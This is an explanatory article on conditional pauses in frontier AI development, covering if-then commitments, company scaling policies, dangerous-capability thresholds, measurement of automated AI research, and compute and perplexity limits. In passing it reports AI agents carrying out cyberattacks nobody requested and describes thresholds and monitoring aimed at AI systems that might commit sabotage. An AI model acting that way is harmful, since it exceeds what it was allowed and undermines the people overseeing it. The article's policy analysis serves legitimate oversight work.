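# Conditional and threshold-triggered pauses in frontier AI development

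## What a conditional pause is and where the idea came from

A conditional pause is a plan to keep developing AI until a condition stated in advance is met, and then to stop until the developer meets a second condition, usually that certain protections work. An unconditional pause begins now or on a fixed date, regardless of test results. Both ideas concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

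The simplest conditional pause is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In his example, a model's advice could give a person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that causes a catastrophe. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that, in practice, the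 developer would probably have to pause further development earlier, at the first warning signs.

The example contains the five parts that any conditional pause needs. The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the ability to coach a novice through building a weapon. The measurement is the set of tests that show how close a model is to that ability. In the declaration, someone with the authority to decide concludes from the tests that the model has met the trigger. The halt covers deployment, storage and probably further development. The exit condition is a demonstration that determined people fail to extract the advice and that thieves are unlikely to get the model.

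In his example, Karnofsky describes the trigger and the measurement in detail but says little about the declaration. He reports that two companies' policies involved the board of directors or the wider company in key decisions, and he hoped that outside auditors and eventually regulators would take on more of the job.

### The vocabulary of triggers and safeguards

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Later training adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and carries out longer tasks. A pause has to specify which stage it covers, because a ban on new pretraining runs would still let a company make an existing model more capable.

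A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. For the weapons example, the ideal evaluation would give determined novices basic equipment and access to the model, and see whether they built the weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would produce weapons. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Researchers can set novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, use the transcripts to find the steps where advice helps most, and build quicker tests based on those steps. The easiest method, and the most common when he wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

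The inexpensive tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a poor score is decent evidence that a model is far from the tripwire. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, since the model may have memorized similar questions, or may know the facts but be unable to guide a beginner through the work. A poor score can also mislead if the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. To allow for these errors, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when evaluations suggest the dangerous ability is near rather than waiting for proof that it has arrived.

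A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Some safeguards limit how the model is used, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or having a second AI system watch for them. Others protect the weights. The weapons commitment needs both kinds, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. To check the first kind, a developer can use a "red team", a group that tries to get the dangerous behavior out of the model and approves the safeguards only if it can't.

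A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a weak model, the argument can be short. For example, a model that does badly on easy biology questions could hardly serve as an expert adviser. Once a model passes the trigger, that argument no longer holds, and the case has to rely on the safeguards.

### Other ways to stop, or not to stop

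By autumn 2023, people debating AI policy were considering a range of options, with the conditional pause near the middle.

| Option | What starts a halt | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Release and fix | Harm that appears after release, for the system concerned | A repair or new mitigation |
| Conditional pause | A model reaches a set level of risk on fairly standard evaluations | Evidence from the developer that the risk will not arise |
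| Unconditional temporary pause | A date; the halt covers models above a set size | A different system of governance, or a violation that the ban fails to prevent |
| Unconditional permanent pause | A date; the halt covers all progress toward general AI | No planned end, though one variant allows a closely monitored government project |

Companies handle most new technology through iterative deployment, or "release and fix", in which they release a product, watch for harm, and then design remedies or withdraw it. A conditional pause moves the check to before the harm. One version from the 2023 debate concerned models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. A developer would have to pause once its model could do 80 percent of the subtasks this requires with 80 percent reliability, and could continue after showing that the associated risks would not arise.

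The best-known demand for an unconditional pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, while other AI research continued. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

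The letter uses GPT-4 only to mark which training runs should stop, and the halt was to begin at once, regardless of any test result. The letter set a minimum duration but no clear condition for ending the halt, only the hope that the protocols would be ready. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from later in 2023 for developers to pause together when evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities, also notes that none of the moratorium calls of the time was tied to such evaluations. It cites a survey of 51 experts, of whom 98 percent agreed that laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities and 93 percent that they should pause development on finding "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The experts broadly agreed on the principle, but each was free to decide what "sufficiently" meant, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the threshold.

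### From scaling policies to pacing

The conditional pause became company policy in September 2023. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR, had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says the aim is to keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a version of the same text posted to an online forum, says such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until the protections improve. Supporters saw this as a pause proposal with the details filled in. *RSPs are pauses done right* describes its core as "evaluation-gated scaling", in which a laboratory may build a bigger model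 only if test results permit it.

Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals in the announcement with originating the framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the policy's most notable feature was perhaps its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. (Anthropic has since given up this commitment.) "Scaling" meant any general increase in capability, whether from more computing power or from better algorithms. Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with biosafety, which is that the highest biosafety levels deal with germs that already exist, while the higher AI levels described systems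 nobody had built. It therefore left those AI levels undefined for the time being and called this "building the airplane while flying it".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and the early promises differed in strength. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI rated its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk and ruled out further development of any model that still rated "critical" after mitigation. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols" if a model reached a threshold before the mitigations were ready, so it could respond without pausing. Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to write similar frameworks.

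In his primer from that year, Karnofsky tried to turn a handful of company documents into a general scheme that regulators could also adopt. He thought if-then commitments could appeal both to people who expected dangerous capabilities soon and to people who expected them late or never, since the second group would be agreeing to little more than running tests. He imagined voluntary policies first, then industry standards and outside audits, and regulation perhaps about two years later. He considered the scheme suitable for dangers that a developer can name in advance and prevent, but a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

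By 2026 the worry had shifted toward the speed of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how much of the company's research and engineering its Claude models had taken over. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making a small training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The models' average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

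The evidence on research judgment was more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Favaro and Clark concluded that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

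They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expected that Anthropic would use it if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional pause differs from Karnofsky's because it depends on what competitors do. They wrote that a company acting alone could stop at once, but that this would mainly change who was in the lead. They proposed no capability threshold. They thought a credible pause would have to settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they left those questions open.

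The following month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

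The signers asked for preparation but did not call for a slowdown at that point. Zvi points out that this let people sign who disagreed about whether one was needed. One OpenAI signer wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another promised to fight to keep development from pausing forever.

"Pacing" is a wider term than "pausing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the letter, defines it as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level get built, and lists a temporary pause as one of four options. The other three would let development continue but constrain how companies divide their computing power, which models they may use for AI research, or how much risk they may take. Pacing can also depend on a trigger. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August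 2026, proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and putting pressure on companies only after one is exceeded.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the word "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He used it to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training or technical progress. He proposed starting with evaluators who have roughly an employee's access to each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. The pause calls of 2023 had made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He said he changed his position because AI was now speeding up its own development and a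 swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. In the same sentence he allowed for a small conditional pause, saying that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade the company. His legislative proposals would also let the government block the training or release of an individual model that presents an unacceptable risk, so the kind of pacing regime he wants could still halt particular projects.

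Some people still advocate an unconditional pause. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

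## Triggers based on dangerous capabilities

The frameworks that AI companies have published since 2023 rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. The people who write a threshold start with a catastrophe and describe how someone could cause it. They then find the step that stops most people today and ask whether an AI model could make it easier. Finally, they choose a task that resembles that step and is safe to test, and decide how well a model must do on it to meet the threshold.

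### How to build a tripwire

In their early frameworks, companies gave little explanation of how they had chosen the thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the reasoning for six candidate thresholds. One concerns a government with a modest chemical or biological weapons program, a more capable actor than the novice in his earlier primer.

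In this scenario, the program secretly develops a weapon far more damaging than its own staff could design. Today it lacks the expertise, since few people have the necessary skill and recruiting them into a secret project is difficult and risky. A model that could do these experts' work would remove that obstacle. Karnofsky sets the tripwire at AI that would let several such programs match what a well-funded group of leading specialists could have developed and deployed in 2023. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as experts begin to use AI.

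Karnofsky suggests a test in which people with roughly the training of staff in a second-tier weapons program use the model to attempt safe, legal work that ordinarily takes top-tier expertise. The pass mark, based on the tripwire, is work as good as a top-tier team's. He cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon with basic support and no classified information.

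Karnofsky has five criteria for a good tripwire. One is that the capability must belong to a plausible threat, meaning that a widely available model with that capability and no special protections would add to the risks society already faces. Another is that protection must be difficult. If a simple filter solved the problem, the developer could install it and would not need to promise a pause in advance. In the weapons example, the developer would have to withstand government-backed attempts to steal the model or to "jailbreak" it (get it to break its own rules). Karnofsky thought both kinds of protection might take breakthroughs.

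Karnofsky looked for capabilities that posed a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, after allowing for the defenses people would put up once they saw what the models could do. Fraud might not qualify, because banks would respond to the early cases with better detection. An engineered weapon plausibly does, since COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars and such a weapon could be worse.

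The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon, so Karnofsky mostly sticks to things that some human experts can already do and that a remote worker could do through a computer. Finally, the wording has to be specific enough to design a "limit eval" from it, which is his term for the hardest test of the capability that testers could in principle run within a year or so.

The trial with second-tier staff is a limit eval, and testers can use it to interpret the cheaper tests. If doing well in the trial requires knowing certain technical facts, a model that doesn't know them would fail, so the testers don't need to run the trial. A model that passes the limit eval might still fall short in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.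 Without a default like this, a company could keep asking for a better test indefinitely.

His other tripwires cover helping novices make weapons, much cheaper professional persuasion, two kinds of cyberattack capability, and automated AI research. He calls the list a sketch, and thinks the case that the cyber capabilities could cause very high damage is probably weaker than the case for some of the others. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

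### What the companies' thresholds require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July pairs each threshold with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to take the first set regardless of what its competitors do. The second set contains measures it thinks every frontier developer should take, but it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

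| Threshold | Anthropic's key words | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | Maintain or improve current protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, vetted access and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
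| New chemical and biological weapons | AI can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits such work | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and brief policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, with much stronger security for the weights |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavily relied-on AI systems could plausibly "carry out sabotage" that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not do so |
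| Automated research | AI can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier teams | Ambitious security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments and risk reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons closely resembles Karnofsky's state-program tripwire. Several footnotes define it in terms of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, doing work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

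None of Anthropic's own plans in the table includes a halt. In an appendix, however, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In late November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

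Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattack, but OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as one of three areas in its *Preparedness Framework*, along with biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for each area. A "High" capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a "Critical" one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". So a model that helps more people carry out a familiar attack would be High, and one that enables an attack nobody could carry out before would be Critical.

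OpenAI requires safeguards for any model whose cybersecurity capability reaches High, the rating it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models. At the Critical level, the concern extends to development inside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process".

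The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework had "critical capability levels". Karnofsky quotes one for biology, which described a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". This is close to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. That version did not oblige the company to pause when a model reached a level.

### Automated AI research

The most discussed trigger in 2026 is automated AI research, where the danger is indirect. Karnofsky estimated that the top frontier teams each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers. A model able to do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then speed up so much that the other dangerous capabilities arrived before anyone had prepared for them, and a lead of a few months could give one company or country far more capable AI than anyone else. Experts disagree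 about how likely this is. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that some observers see the use of AI in laboratories as a step toward full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Anthropic's policy offers two ways to meet the threshold. Its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Alternatively, Anthropic might "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must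 seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two normal years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so a company would have to achieve that in a single year to meet the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the research effort may produce less than twice the progress.

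If Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans to make its internal search for jailbreaks more effective than the combined efforts of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of this goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, as completed on 6 October 2026. A model past the threshold also counts as "highly capable", so Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it.

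#### Ways to measure it

One approach is to give models research tasks and score the results. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings from its code and data, Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, after which the test could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. Even a perfect score would not show how much a model speeds up work in a real laboratory, where a project can take months and require a large computing budget.

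A company can also survey its researchers about how much the models help them, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such questions.

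In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

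By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and did none of the measured work with complete autonomy. The exact figures are uncertain because one Claude model graded work done by another, but the growth is striking. However, Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, the whole job would take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast, well short of a doubling. The real speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, if the remaining human tasks delay everything else.

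Anthropic's threshold concerns the rate of progress itself, which METR tried to estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding nineteen months (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

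Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

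### Disagreement near the threshold

The main weakness of capability thresholds is how much they depend on words such as "significantly". Suppose 1 percent of novices in a trial complete a stand-in for a weapons task on their own, and 6 percent complete it with a model's help. One reader could reasonably call the sixfold increase significant and start the pause. Another could reasonably decide against a pause because 94 percent still failed, and because 6 percent is below the 10 percent that Karnofsky suggested in his primer as a "substantial chance" of success.

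Karnofsky similarly criticized vague wording in the 2024 frameworks, including OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance". He thought it did little harm while models still failed the easy tests. Once models do well on those tests, the company has to design harder ones, and vague wording gives it wide freedom to decide what they should be. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

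Numerical thresholds leave less room for disagreement but do not eliminate it. Anthropic's automated-research threshold specifies a factor of two, but in April 2026 the company had to clarify that this referred to progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. That August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

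METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. After reading METR's later assessment, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Four days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

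The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no bearing on how dangerous the models are, and much of this dispute was about which side of an arbitrary line an uncertain estimate fell on. But the dispute also supports the usual reply to the complaint about vagueness, which is that a company with an imprecise threshold still has to check whether it has crossed it. Without the threshold, Anthropic would have had less reason to estimate its own acceleration, and METR would have had no published standard to compare the estimate with. An earlier version of the threshold had a similar effect in February 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below it. Anthropic admitted that ruling out a crossing had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore did not rely on those assessments alone, and published a report on the risk that the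 model might commit sabotage.

The reply works better for a threshold that triggers an investigation than for one meant to stop development. A company can examine the evidence carefully, find that it supports either answer, and continue development. To prevent that, the rule has to specify in advance who bears the burden of proof. Karnofsky's default for limit evals puts it on the developer. OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity in 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, instead of waiting until it had confirmed them. The safeguards or the halt then apply even when reasonable people disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. The drawback is that a developer will sometimes hold back a model that was never dangerous.

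## Triggers based on computing power, prediction loss and general ability scores

Some people prefer a numerical trigger, which a developer can determine before, during or soon after training, because it avoids disputes over words such as "significantly". A general measure also doesn't require anyone to guess the danger in advance, unlike a biology test, which can only detect biological risks. The main candidates are the amount of computing power used in a training run, the model's error in predicting text, and a combined score from many ordinary ability tests.

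### Training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion FLOP, or 10²⁴. The developer knows the number of weights and tokens in advance, so a limit on compute can stop a run before it starts.

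The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards premature superintelligence as an extinction risk, has proposed a limit of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The halt would begin when the agreement took effect, whether or not a dangerous model had appeared, and the threshold would determine which runs had to stop.

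The limit is below the amount of computing power used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

A fixed limit also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. A model that takes C FLOP to train today will then take C / 3ᵗ after t years. For a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1, the requirement falls from 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 4.4 × 10²³ after two, and it drops below MIRI's limit after about fifteen months. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the limit,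 would fall below the limit in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and would allow the coalition to change the limit. They would also restrict research into better algorithms.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models give their developers extra safety duties. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, in many cases far less, including models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶.

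Computing power still matters a great deal, because companies use it for experiments, for generating training data and for later stages of training. One response is to limit all of it. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of the work that such a limit would cover, and prefers including some harmless work to missing real capability research. The limit would then apply even if a company replaced one enormous run with thousands of small experiments. But somebody would have to classify the company's work, so the amount of computing power that counts toward the limit could no longer be read off directly.

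### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for n tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

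Suppose the model gave the four correct tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22, and their average, 0.75, is the loss. A better model might have given 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for a loss of 0.54. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity is about 2.1, so it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss.

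Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. A company that learns to train the same model with a third of the compute could then reach a lower loss under a compute limit, but not under a loss limit.

#### OpenAI's proposal

In early October, people from the leading companies, nonprofits and government debated capping how smart a model may be at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley (Newton, 2026, *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure for such a cap in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of text, so developers should track progress in prediction. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they would help competitors.

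The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased November model reached 0.73. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki associates a score of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks companies may not be testing for them. He also expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in that range.

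Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then set the next limit. This is a conditional pause, in which a loss value triggers the pause and the milestone ends it. However, Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

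Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest perplexity as a measure. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their argument that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

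In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair until someone supplies a value. Perplexity also fits the first principle poorly because it has no built-in comparison with people, so someone would have to decide which score corresponds to "too far ahead of us".

#### Comparing one company's loss with another's

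Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this changes the score. In the example above, the four probabilities multiply to 0.05. If another company's model gave the same passage the same overall probability but divided it into six tokens, its loss would be 0.50 instead of 0.75, although it predicted the passage no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit. The score also depends on the test text, and OpenAI measured its published figures on its own code.

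This problem looks solvable. Researchers can measure loss per character rather than per token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies.

#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and agreed that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

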